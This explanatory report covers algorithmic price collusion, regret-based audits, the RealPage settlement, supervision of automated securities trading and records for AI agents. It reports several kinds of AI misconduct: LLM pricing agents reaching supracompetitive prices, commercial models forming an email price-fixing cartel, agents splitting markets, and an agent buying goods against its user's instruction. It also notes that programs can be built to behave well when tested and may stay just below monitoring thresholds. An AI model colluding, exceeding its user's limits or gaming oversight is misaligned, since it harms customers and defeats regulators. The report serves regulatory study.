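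It would be illegal for the owners to agree to charge $5, but their programs can reach that price without any agreement. Suppose both shops charge $5 and B's program copies whatever A charged the day before. If A cuts its price to $4 for one day, it earns an extra $20. The next day A is back at $5 while B charges $4, and A earns $60 instead of $150. A program that experiments for long enough can learn that price cuts reduce its total earnings, and stay at $5.

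An audit of either shop might find nothing wrong. A's program has one instruction, to earn as much as possible. If the auditor ran it against a simulated rival that always charged $5, it would learn to charge $4, as a competitive shop should. B's program matches its rival's price, which many honest retailers promise to do. The auditor would also find no agreement between the shops, and US courts now require one before they hold firms liable for fixing prices. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) point out in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that the Supreme Court has described collusion without an agreement as "not in itself unlawful".

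In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in simulations that simple programs could learn to set prices above the competitive level using Q-learning, a method that keeps a running score for each possible action. Other economists doubted that the programs had learned to collude, and suggested that they had not explored enough to discover that undercutting was profitable. Q-learning also needs a long and costly training period, so it was unclear whether the result applied to real firms.

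### German petrol stations

German petrol stations have had to report their price changes to the federal cartel office since 2013, which gave economists a detailed record of how competing stations react to one another. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used this record in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017.

No public list showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from structural breaks. These are sudden, lasting changes in a station's behaviour, such as in how often it changed its price or how quickly it responded to a rival. Most of the breaks came around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method.

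A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might buy software when its local market is already changing. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters as an instrument, a factor that makes adoption at a station more likely but shouldn't otherwise affect its margins. (A chain doesn't usually choose its software because of conditions on one street.)

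Assad and colleagues reported in a 2021 draft that margins rose after stations adopted pricing software, but only at stations with local competitors. If the software had only become better at predicting demand, margins should have risen at stations without competitors too. In their 2020 working paper, they reported that in markets with two stations, margins didn't change when one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did.

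The 28% figure is preliminary, since the study went through several revisions before it appeared in a journal in 2024. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), written by two of the study's co-authors, summarises the version then in press. It reports an effect in the same direction, with adoption increasing margins, and more so in competitive markets.

A regulator who examined the first station to adopt a pricing program in a two-station town would have seen no effect on margins, because margins rose only after the second station adopted one too. The study can't show how the programs raised margins. They may have learned to punish price cuts, or they may have reacted so quickly that cutting prices no longer won customers. Drivers pay more either way, but a regulator would need to know which explanation is right to choose a remedy.

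### Language models that set prices

Language models are already trained, so a firm can use one to set prices immediately. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed such agents in the kind of market Calvano and colleagues had used. In the standard version of that market, a product costs $1 to make, competition would lead two firms to charge about $1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge about $1.92. Each firm earns about 50% more profit when both charge the higher price.

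After each period, each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales. It had to work out for itself how customers respond to prices. Its instructions, written in everyday language, were to maximise long-term profit. They didn't mention collusion, retaliation or price wars, or that the competitor was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

Pairs of agents quickly and consistently reached supracompetitive prices. Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions that differed in only a few lines. One repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to supracompetitive prices, but the first brought profits close to what a monopolist would earn. A regulator reading either set of instructions would have little reason to object.

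The agents wrote out their reasoning, so the researchers could test why the agents kept prices high. Under the instructions that produced higher prices, agents wrote more about avoiding price wars. The researchers reset a run to an earlier point and replaced an agent's latest reasoning with a passage from another run that recommended avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without the replacement. Concern about price wars therefore seems to be part of the cause, at least when it appears in an agent's written reasoning. The agents also responded to low prices by pricing low themselves for several periods, less strongly over time, much as B's program did to A.

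These results held when the researchers added random changes in demand, paired different kinds of pricing program, and used GPT-5.2, a much newer model than the one in the original experiments. A formula still determined what customers bought, and no outside firm could enter the market to undercut the pair.

Agents that can send messages may collude more openly. In a 2026 study, Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with the testing company Andon Labs to put 20 commercial models in charge of simulated vending-machine businesses for a year. Each agent started with $500 and a small stock of snacks, and had to find suppliers, set prices and handle complaints. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit but neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct. In some runs, four agents competed in one market and could email each other.

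The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes three agents that formed a price-fixing cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member discovered another was undercutting the agreed price. The article doesn't report how often cartels formed, so the episode shows that current models can fix prices deliberately but not how likely they are to. The agents also left emails, the kind of evidence courts already look for, which makes this an easier case for an auditor than the experiments by Fish and colleagues, where the agents left no such messages.

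### The regret test

If there is no agreement to find, an auditor could examine the pricing program. Hartline and colleagues argue that it is hard to tell from a neural network's code what it will do, and that tests cover only a few of the situations it will meet. They add that a firm can design a program to behave well when tested, as Volkswagen did for emissions tests. They propose a statistical test that uses a seller's past prices and sales and requires no access to its code.

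The test measures regret, the extra profit a seller could have made by replacing its prices with others while everyone else behaved as they did. If a seller with unit cost *c* charges *p* on day *t* and sells *xₜ*(*p*) units, its profit is:

*uₜ*(*p*) = (*p* − *c*) *xₜ*(*p*)

Let *σ* be a replacement rule, such as "charge $4 on every day when you charged $5". The seller's calibrated regret over *T* days is its average gain from the best such rule:

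*R* = max over *σ* of (1/*T*) Σ [ *uₜ*(*σ*(*pₜ*)) − *uₜ*(*pₜ*) ]

Suppose both charger shops always charge $5. Shop A earns $150 a day but would have earned $170 at $4, so its regret is $20 a day. If both always charge $4, any price change would lower A's profit, so its regret is zero. Hartline and colleagues count a seller as non-collusive if its regret approaches zero as the data accumulates.

The test deliberately excludes how B would have reacted if A had cut its price to $4, because Hartline and colleagues define collusion as keeping a price that is worth keeping only for fear of a rival's reaction. A's owner therefore can't justify A's price by objecting that B would have matched the cut.

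"Calibrated" means that the rule can replace each price separately. A weaker form of regret compares a seller's profit with what one fixed price would have earned, and misses some collusion. Hartline and colleagues describe a seller that can recognise customers with little to spend. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same high price as its rival. No single price would earn it more, so it passes the weaker test. But it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

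### What the auditor needs to know

To calculate A's regret, the auditor has to know how many chargers A would have sold at $4 on days when it charged $5. Nobody observes this directly, so the original test requires A's program to try every price occasionally. The auditor needs three records for each day: the probability the program gave to each price, the price A charged, and the number of chargers A sold. The auditor doesn't need B's records. Posted prices alone, like those in the German petrol data, would not be enough.

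Suppose A's program charges $5 with a probability of 90%, and $3 and $4 with a probability of 5% each, while B stays at $5. Each day, the auditor divides A's sales by the probability of the price it charged, and enters zero for the other two prices. When A charges $4, it sells 85 chargers, so the estimate for $4 is 85/0.05 = 1,700 on those days and zero on all others. Each daily estimate is far off, but A charges $4 on about 5 days in 100, so the estimates average about 5 × 1,700/100 = 85, which is A's actual sales at $4.

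The auditor can now find the best replacement for each price:

| Price A charged | Share of days | Profit | Best replacement | Gain on those days | Average gain over all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 90% | $150 | $4 | $20 | $18 |
| $4 | 5% | $170 | None | $0 | $0 |
| $3 | 5% | $110 | $4 | $60 | $3 |

A's regret is $21 a day. The auditor sets a target *r*, say $5, and passes a seller if its estimated regret plus a margin of error is at most 2*r*, or $10, so A fails. Suppose instead that a seller faced a rival charging $4, and charged $4 itself on 90% of days and each of the other prices on 5%. Its regret would be only $3.50 a day, all from trying the other prices.

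The margin of error is a serious practical problem. With *k* possible prices, a highest price of *p̄*, a smallest probability *π* for any price and an accepted error rate of *α*, the number of days that guarantees an accurate result is:

*T* = 2 ln(2*k*²/*α*) · (*kp̄*/*r*)² · (1/*π* + 1)²

The formula measures demand as a share of its maximum, which is 110 chargers here, so *r* becomes 5/110. With three prices, a smallest probability of 5% and an error rate of 5%, the formula gives about 565 million days. This is a worst case, since the test allows demand to change in any way from day to day. But a seller with too little data fails because the margin of error alone exceeds the limit, so no charger shop could pass. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) acknowledges that the method is better suited to online markets with very frequent transactions.

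Their refinement no longer requires the seller to try every price. For a price the seller never charged, the auditor assumes the highest demand consistent with the data. Because demand doesn't rise with price, this is the demand at the next lower price the seller did charge, or the maximum possible demand if the seller charged no lower price.

Suppose A always charges $4 against a rival at $4 and sells 55 chargers a day. At $3 it could have sold at most 110, for a profit of $110, which is no more than it earns now. At $5 it could have sold at most 55, for a profit of $165, so its assumed regret is $55 and it fails. A can show that it sells only 20 at $5 by occasionally charging that price, and it never has to charge $3.

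### Hiding behind a higher cost

The auditor may not know what a seller's goods cost. The test therefore tries every plausible cost and uses the one that gives the lowest regret. With both shops at $5, A sells 50 chargers, and would have sold 85 at $4. Its gain from switching is:

85(4 − *c*) − 50(5 − *c*) = 90 − 35*c*

This is $20 at the true cost of $2 but −$1 at a cost of $2.60, so a shop with the higher cost would be right to charge $5. If the auditor accepts $2.60 as a plausible cost, A passes the audit.

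Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same weakness with programs that had the correct costs. They ran two Q-learning programs for a million rounds and repeated the simulation 100 times. The programs usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. One seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a limit of 0.006, the verdict depended on whether the auditor considered 0.3 a plausible cost.

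A regulator can narrow the range of possible costs by examining invoices or comparing similar firms, and could require pricing software to record the cost each user enters. These steps would make the audit slower and more like an ordinary competition investigation, but without reliable cost data, passing the audit is weak evidence that an algorithm is not colluding.

A pass also applies only to the period covered. A seller whose program chooses at random whether to collude will pass if the program happens to choose not to, because the test uses only the prices charged. A seller whose program is bad at pricing can fail without colluding. Hartline, Wang and Zhang think this is acceptable because good pricing programs are easy to obtain.

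### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can stay far above the competitive level when one seller uses a program that would pass the regret test and the other doesn't react to its rival.

In a simplified market, 100 customers a day buy from whichever of two shops, A and B, is cheaper. Prices are whole dollars from $1 to $10, and the shops have no costs. Competition would normally push the price down to a dollar or two. But B's owner tosses a coin every morning and charges $10 for heads and $5 for tails. A's pricing program learns to charge $9. A then sells to everyone on half the days and earns an average of $450 a day, whereas at $4 it would sell to everyone every day but earn only $400. B sells to everyone on the other days and earns an average of $250 a day. Customers pay an average of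 $7.

A has no regret, because $9 is its best price. B can't be threatening A, since its prices don't depend on anything A does. In the general result, the first seller can use any program whose regret vanishes, and the second can use any method that earns at least as much as random pricing. Both then earn a substantial share of what a monopolist would. The proof guarantees only small shares, but calculations by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that prices would be at least 74% of the monopoly price.

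Hartline, Wang and Zhang reply that the audit would catch the second seller, B. A charges $9 every day, so B could have earned $800 a day by charging $8. B's regret is $550, so it fails the audit. More generally, they say, two sellers can't both have vanishing calibrated regret while keeping prices above the competitive level. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues agree that both sellers need to meet the condition. The audit therefore works only if the regulator checks every significant seller. If it audits A alone, it will find no fault, even though customers pay $7.

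B's owner also has a reasonable defence. If B charged $8 every day, A's program would soon learn to charge $7, and the two would undercut each other until neither earned much. Tossing a coin is better business and involves no contact with A. To pass the test, B would have to set prices as if A would never react. In 1988 the American judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to do that, and his question is one reason US law tolerates tacit collusion. The regret test offers a way to measure whether a firm has complied with such an order, but lawmakers would still have to decide whether the order is fair.

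Some researchers would not call B's behaviour collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) distinguishes collusion, in which several firms jointly keep prices up, from the broader category of anti-competitive algorithmic pricing. The distinction matters for deciding whom to punish, but it doesn't change the $7 that customers pay.

### The RealPage settlement

The best-known US case avoids these difficulties because it concerns shared information. In 2024 the Department of Justice sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data and that its software used the data to align their rents. If so, the competitors passed information through the software, which makes the case much closer to one about an ordinary agreement.

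RealPage and the U.S. Department of Justice announced a settlement with no financial penalty on 24 November 2025, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) says the settlement is meant to keep competitively sensitive information out of the rent-setting process in RealPage's software and to end practices that align prices. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports that RealPage must stop using competitors' nonpublic information when the software recommends a rent, and stop training its models on data from active leases. According to ProPublica, RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limit rent decreases or align competitors' prices, and cooperate with the government's case against landlords.

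Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* that a federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026. Earlier that month, the government had defended it against a group that wanted stronger enforcement. In the landlords' separate cases, the judge approved a settlement with Greystar in March and had issued a final judgment for LivCor by the start of July.

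The settlement provides for a court-appointed monitor, here a person or firm rather than software, to make sure that RealPage complies. The monitor's task is easier than that of an auditor using the regret test. The monitor can use code, data records and interviews to determine whether confidential rents enter a calculation, and doesn't need to know what a competitive rent would be.

The language models tested by Fish and colleagues could have followed the settlement's rules on data and still reached supracompetitive prices, because they used only their own sales and the prices both firms had posted. Posted prices can even be public by law, as German petrol prices are. San Francisco chose a blunter remedy in 2024 and banned automated rent-setting. Hartline, Wang and Zhang criticise the ban because some pricing programs make markets more competitive.

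### Rules for a whole market

Another approach is to monitor the whole market and penalise firms when its results suggest collusion. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models in a Cournot market, where firms decide how much to produce and total output determines the price. Each experiment had two firms and two products, and each firm could make one of the products more cheaply.

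The experiment built on *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), which found that language models divide such a market between them. Each firm concentrates on one product and leaves the other to its rival, so both face less competition. This happened in all 10 of that study's runs with different costs.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the agents simply maximised profit. In the second, their instructions also prohibited collusion. In the third, a program monitored the firms' output for signs of collusion such as simultaneous changes, high concentration and specialisation in one product. A firm that triggered the rules received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and finally a temporary ban from the market. It could return to good standing by changing its behaviour. The rules were public, and an append-only log recorded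 every step.

A rule of this kind works if *pS* ≥ Δ*π*, where *p* is the probability of detection, *S* is the penalty and Δ*π* is the profit from colluding. The charger shops each gain $40 a day by charging $5 instead of $4. If a monitor had a 25% chance of catching them on any day, the penalty would have to be at least $160 per shop.

Each set of conditions had 90 runs, using pairs drawn from GPT-5 mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4 by how much more specialised and concentrated the market was than under ordinary competition:

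| | No rules | Prohibition in instructions | Monitor and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (grade 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

Telling the agents not to collude made little difference, and pairs of GPT-5 mini agents colluded more when given this instruction. Firms that rely only on such an instruction for compliance have reason to worry.

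The results for penalties are promising but probably overstate their effect, because the monitor penalised specialisation and concentration, the same two things the grades measure. Agents could therefore improve their grade without competing harder in other ways. Profits fell by 16%, but the fines account for some of that. The monitor also did more than threaten penalties, taking action in 81 of the 90 runs and issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. In a real market, some of those fines would probably fall on firms that had specialised because they were good at making one product, and those firms would appeal.

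Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two firms, which couldn't communicate, and that firms might learn to stay just below the thresholds. An online marketplace could run the monitor for its sellers, since it already sees their prices and sales and can suspend their accounts. To monitor petrol stations or landlords, a public authority would need the power to collect sales figures as well as prices, and a legal basis for fining firms that had made no agreement.

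## Supervising automated securities trading

Programs send most of the orders on large stock exchanges. They belong to hundreds of competing firms that keep their methods secret, and they react to one another through prices, as the pricing programs at rival petrol stations do. For over a decade, regulators have required firms to test, limit and record these programs, so there is experience of what supervision can do.

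Many of the rules respond to one of two failures. On 6 May 2010, prices collapsed although most firms' programs worked as intended. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost control of its own software.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Two agencies investigated: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares.

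Share prices were already falling that day on news about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program sold at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In a similar sale earlier, the company had used methods that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

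A volume target is risky because volume can rise without any new buyers. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If other traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, it sells 3,600. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, did much of this passing back and forth. CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* give the sequence:

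| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | Waddell & Reed's sale begins |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3%. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets buy futures and sell shares, so shares fall too |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | CME software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price steadies and recovers |
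| By 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

Individual shares went through a second crisis. Most market participants had set limits that stopped their programs after a sudden price change, according to the summary of the official findings in *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021). Each limit made sense for its own firm, but together the limits removed most of the buyers. Some of the remaining offers were "stub quotes", placeholder prices such as a penny, which dealers posted only because the rules required them to quote a price. Shares in the consultancy Accenture briefly traded at one cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

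### The dispute over the cause

The agencies' staff published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and a final report after 147 days, on 30 September. The final report gives Waddell & Reed's sale the central role, but describes a market that was already short of buyers. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". CME Group (2015) maintained that the futures market did not cause the crash and said regulators agreed, which is hard to reconcile with an official account that starts with a sale of futures.

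Economists have concentrated on why one sale had such a large effect. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, using CFTC data, found that high-frequency traders made the crash worse by competing for the few remaining buyers, but didn't cause it. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) lists other explanations, including Cespa and Foucault's account of a loop in which traders learn less from prices as trading dries up, and become even less willing to trade. This is compatible with the official account, since the sale could have started the loop.

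In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone can accept them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. The CFTC (2015) alleged that this contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. According to the CFTC, Sarao later admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. A court ordered him to pay more than $38 million.

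Sarao's admission established that he broke the law, but not how much he contributed to the crash. The criminal complaint, published in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, alleges only that he added to an imbalance between buy and sell orders, which was one of several causes. He had switched off his spoofing program at about 2:40, shortly before the steepest fall. His orders could still have contributed if they had already frightened off buyers, but other traders' sell orders could have had the same effect.

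Sarao's orders had been in the CME's records since the day of the crash, yet the 2010 report doesn't mention him. Even complete records of what traders did can't show what they would have done if he had stayed out of the market. The lender could rerun the approving agent on a stored application with the income corrected, but nobody can rerun 6 May. The other programs belonged to many firms and have changed since, so researchers can only simulate the market. *Heterogenous criticality* cites simulations in which fewer high-frequency traders or a smaller sell order greatly reduced the fall. That suggests both contributed, if the simulated traders behave like real ones.

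### Knight Capital

Knight Capital's failure was much easier to explain. In the summer of 2012, the firm was installing new software on the eight servers that sent customers' orders to exchanges, and a technician missed one. The new software reused an old on-off setting, which on the missed server activated a function that Knight had abandoned years earlier. That function no longer counted completed trades, so it kept sending orders to exchanges after the customers' orders had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made about four million trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

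Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. Staff later saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced the limit. To fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers started malfunctioning too.

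### One order on its way to the exchange

Suppose a French investment firm uses a program to split large orders into small ones, both in Paris and for US orders sent through a New York broker. The program has to sell 10,000 shares in a US company, at about $50 each, in orders of 100 shares. Like Knight's abandoned function, it doesn't count what it has sold, so it will never stop by itself.

A firm's first chance to catch the fault is before the program starts trading. The EU's RTS 6, a set of technical rules in force since 2018, requires firms to test trading programs away from live markets and then introduce them cautiously, with caps on what they can trade. The French firm would find its fault if it ran a simulated order past the point of completion. Testing the new software would not have protected Knight, because the faulty code was old and ran only on the server that the technician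 had missed.

RTS 6 also requires an annual self-assessment. The firm's risk staff write a report on whether its programs and controls comply, its internal auditors examine the report, and senior managers approve it. All these people work for the firm. The argument for relying on them is that an outsider would need a long time to understand hundreds of secret programs, and that supervisors can demand to see the report. Still, self-certification can become a formality. US rules already required Knight's chief executive to certify its controls every year, and the SEC found that the 2012 certificate didn't state that the controls met the rule.

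The order next reaches the New York broker, which must check it under the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010. Before this rule, some brokers let clients send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them. The rule requires the broker to block orders that look wrong in price or size, or that would take a client past a preset credit limit. The French program's orders are worth $5,000 each, so none looks unusual. But if the credit limit is $2 million and the broker's software adds up the orders, the software will block the 401st. At 100 orders a second, the program reaches the limit in four seconds, after selling 40,000 shares instead of 10,000.

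A limit can also be too loose to prevent much of the damage. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created a $444 billion order. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let through $189 billion. Its trading program sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the rest, and British regulators later fined the bank nearly £62 million. The public rarely hears about mistaken orders that such controls stop completely, so the known cases probably make the controls look less effective than they are.

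The French firm has to monitor its program in real time. RTS 6 requires alerts within five seconds of the triggering event, and a "kill function" that can immediately cancel all the firm's unexecuted orders. At Knight, a kill function could have made the 45-minute failure much shorter, provided someone was willing to use it. It can't reverse completed trades, so the French firm would still have to buy back 30,000 shares. It also can't do much about contagion between firms. The most intense trading on 6 May lasted about 15 seconds, so a person alerted after five seconds would have had ten left to understand the alert. If many firms had then used their kill functions, even more buyers would have left the market.

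### Trading halts

Exchanges therefore run automatic halts that apply to all traders. For large US companies, a share generally can't trade more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If the French program's selling pushes the price from $50 to the lower limit of $47.50 and the price stays there for 15 seconds, every US exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes.

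All US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Late in the afternoon, only the 20% rule applies. In 2010, the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and a fall of that size after 2:30 p.m. would not have caused a halt. According to SEC slides, the S&P 500 fell 8.58% during the flash crash of May 6, 2010, so the current rule would have stopped trading.

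Exchanges need to pause trading together. *Designing a Socio-Technical Business Process for Analyzing Information Quality Requirements* (2020) attributes the flash crash partly to the New York Stock Exchange not pausing when the CME did. Regulators gave a more precise early account, reported in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, in which trading slowed on one exchange while continuing normally on others. Sellers could then move to another exchange, where there might be even fewer buyers.

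The CME's five-second pause is the best-known evidence that halts work, because the E-mini started recovering almost immediately afterwards. Market-wide halts also took effect on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed smoothly each time, although nobody knows what would have happened without them. The record of pauses in single shares is less encouraging. On 24 August 2015, exchanges imposed 1,278 pauses on 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds traded far below the value of the shares they owned, and the pauses made this harder to correct because traders couldn't see current prices for everything a fund held.

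### The Consolidated Audit Trail

None of these controls lets investigators work out afterwards what happened across several firms. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining the older trading records as slow, complex and prone to error. Some records had no field in common, so investigators could not match them reliably. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, to build a single database of orders for shares and options. The exchanges and FINRA declared it complete in July 2024. SIFMA (2026), which represents brokers and investment banks, puts that at almost 14 years after the original proposal.

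Brokers and exchanges report every order, change, cancellation and trade. For one of the French firm's orders, the linked records might look like this:

| Reported by | Event | Broker's number | Routing number | Exchange's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | Receives order from customer C17 | B204 | – | – |
| Broker | Sends order to exchange | B204 | R88 | – |
| Exchange | Accepts order | – | R88 | X951 |
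| Exchange | Executes order | – | – | X951 |

The broker and the exchange each have their own number for the order, but both report R88, so an investigator can start from the trade and work back to customer C17. The customer code is also meant to be the same at every broker. If the French firm spread its orders over four brokers, each with a $2 million limit, it could sell $8 million of shares without breaching any limit, and an investigator could find the total only by linking the records.

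The audit trail traces orders back only as far as the customer. It doesn't record why the French program kept selling, so investigators would have to ask the firm. It also doesn't prove that one event caused another. Sometimes it can't establish which came first, because brokers' clocks can differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds, long enough for a trading program to react many times. The trail also leaves out futures, so investigators of another crash like that of 2010 would still have to combine it with separate records from the CME.

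The database is more clearly useful for finding misconduct. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* reports that the SEC cited its data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, which involves trading ahead of a customer's order to profit from it. The database also remains the SEC's only source of order-level data across markets. These facts do not show that the database is worth its cost.

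In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) database to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million after cost cuts. Costs exceeded the estimate partly because the plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the database received 154 trillion in 2024. The first 2025 budget was about 4.4 times the original estimate for more than ten times the data, so the cost per record was lower than planned, but brokers still have to pay the higher total. Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life* reports that critics also object to the exchanges' control over the budget, since each exchange has a vote and several belong to the same corporate groups.

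Others object that the database lets the government watch ordinary investors. The SEC has responded by removing social security numbers and dates of birth, and later names and addresses, including those of companies. Investigators can still follow C17's orders, but to learn who C17 is they have to request the data from brokers through an older system. SIFMA wants to replace that system with a secure central one. Making an extra request to protect privacy seems reasonable when an investigation takes months, but it would be more of a problem if regulators needed to stop someone within minutes.

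The database's future was still unsettled in late 2026. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that a federal court invalidated the database's funding plan in July 2025 but put the ruling on hold. On 20 November 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed taking direct control and paying its own costs with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would keep reporting substantially the same information. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the 29 current owners would give up the system, but the SEC expects to keep the system's methods for linking records. The proposal would simplify control of the database but make its funding depend on Congress.

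### What financial supervisors ask of AI agents

FINRA's annual oversight report of December 2025 was the first to discuss how brokers should supervise, test, monitor and keep records of AI agents, according to Rhodes and Kang's *Proof of Execution* (2026). FINRA asks firms to consider which systems an agent can reach, when a person should step in, and how to track what the agent does. The report doesn't create new obligations, since brokers' duties of supervision and record-keeping already apply.

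The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), to which national regulators belong, has published a toolkit for supervisors. A law-firm summary on Mondaq describes its four levels of human involvement. At the first and strictest level, a person decides whether to use the system's output. At the second, the system acts only if a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person objects, and at the fourth, it acts without human involvement.

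The French firm could claim the third level for its selling program, because a trader can press the kill button. But the program sends 400 orders in four seconds, too fast for any trader to consider objecting to each one. Supervisors who use this scale should therefore also ask how long a person has to object. IOSCO warns that people may rely too much on AI systems and fail to supervise them properly.

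The toolkit also covers dangers that involve more than one agent, including collusion, cascading failures and many firms' dependence on the same AI provider. The last is a particular concern for trading. If fifty firms' agents use the same language model, they may all interpret a news report the same way and sell at once, and each firm could still stay within its broker's limits and pass its annual self-assessment. A supervisor that examined the firms one at a time would probably miss the problem unless it also compared which models they used.

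### Linking records between companies' agents

Outside securities trading, companies' agents have no equivalent of R88. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that is told to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and buys one anyway. The agent's provider has a record of the user's instruction, the retailer has a record of the order, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

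Luitel proposes a task reference, a random code that would accompany every request an agent makes for one job. Before the agent started, its provider would turn the user's words into precise limits, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and the user would approve them. The provider would then sign a record that ties these limits to the user's account, the agent and the task reference. The retailer would check the signed limits at checkout and, in this example, refuse the sale. Each company would keep the reference in its own tamper-evident log.

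Google's Agent Payments Protocol already provides some of this, including records of the limits a user approved. It doesn't specify how long companies must keep the evidence or who bears the loss. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026 would generally require agents acting for users to keep records, but Luitel points out that it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

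The task reference would connect an action to the permission behind it. The Consolidated Audit Trail doesn't, since it starts when a broker receives an order and can't show whether the French firm's managers wanted 10,000 shares sold or 40,000. Rhodes and Kang go further in recording permissions within one company. In their design, a gateway approves or refuses each action, and a signed, chained record preserves the decision along with the inputs needed to replay it. They prove that nobody could fake a valid record of an unauthorised action without breaking the cryptography or violating one of their assumptions about the installation. One such assumption, as with the invoice monitor, is that no action with lasting effects bypasses the system. They also assume a single gateway, so the proof doesn't cover a purchase that three companies each control in part. The prototype, which their own company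 built, added about 2.7 milliseconds to a simple task, which a high-frequency trader would notice but a shopper wouldn't.

The audit trail has the advantage of being compulsory. Every US broker must report in the same format, and one processor matches the records. Luitel's task reference works only if every retailer, bank and AI company an agent deals with cooperates, and one company that drops the code breaks the chain. Both approaches now protect privacy by using codes instead of names. Luitel would also make the code short-lived and show it only to companies involved in the task, so nobody would hold a central record of everyone's shopping.

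A central record is useful when agents with different tasks affect one another. On 6 May 2010, Waddell & Reed's sale and the high-frequency traders' orders were separate tasks for separate owners. Task references would have grouped each firm's orders correctly but shown no connection between the firms. The same would be true of two shops whose pricing programs keep each other's prices high. To study such effects, an investigator needs everyone's orders in one sequence, including those of people who did nothing wrong.

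## Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack by OpenAI agents

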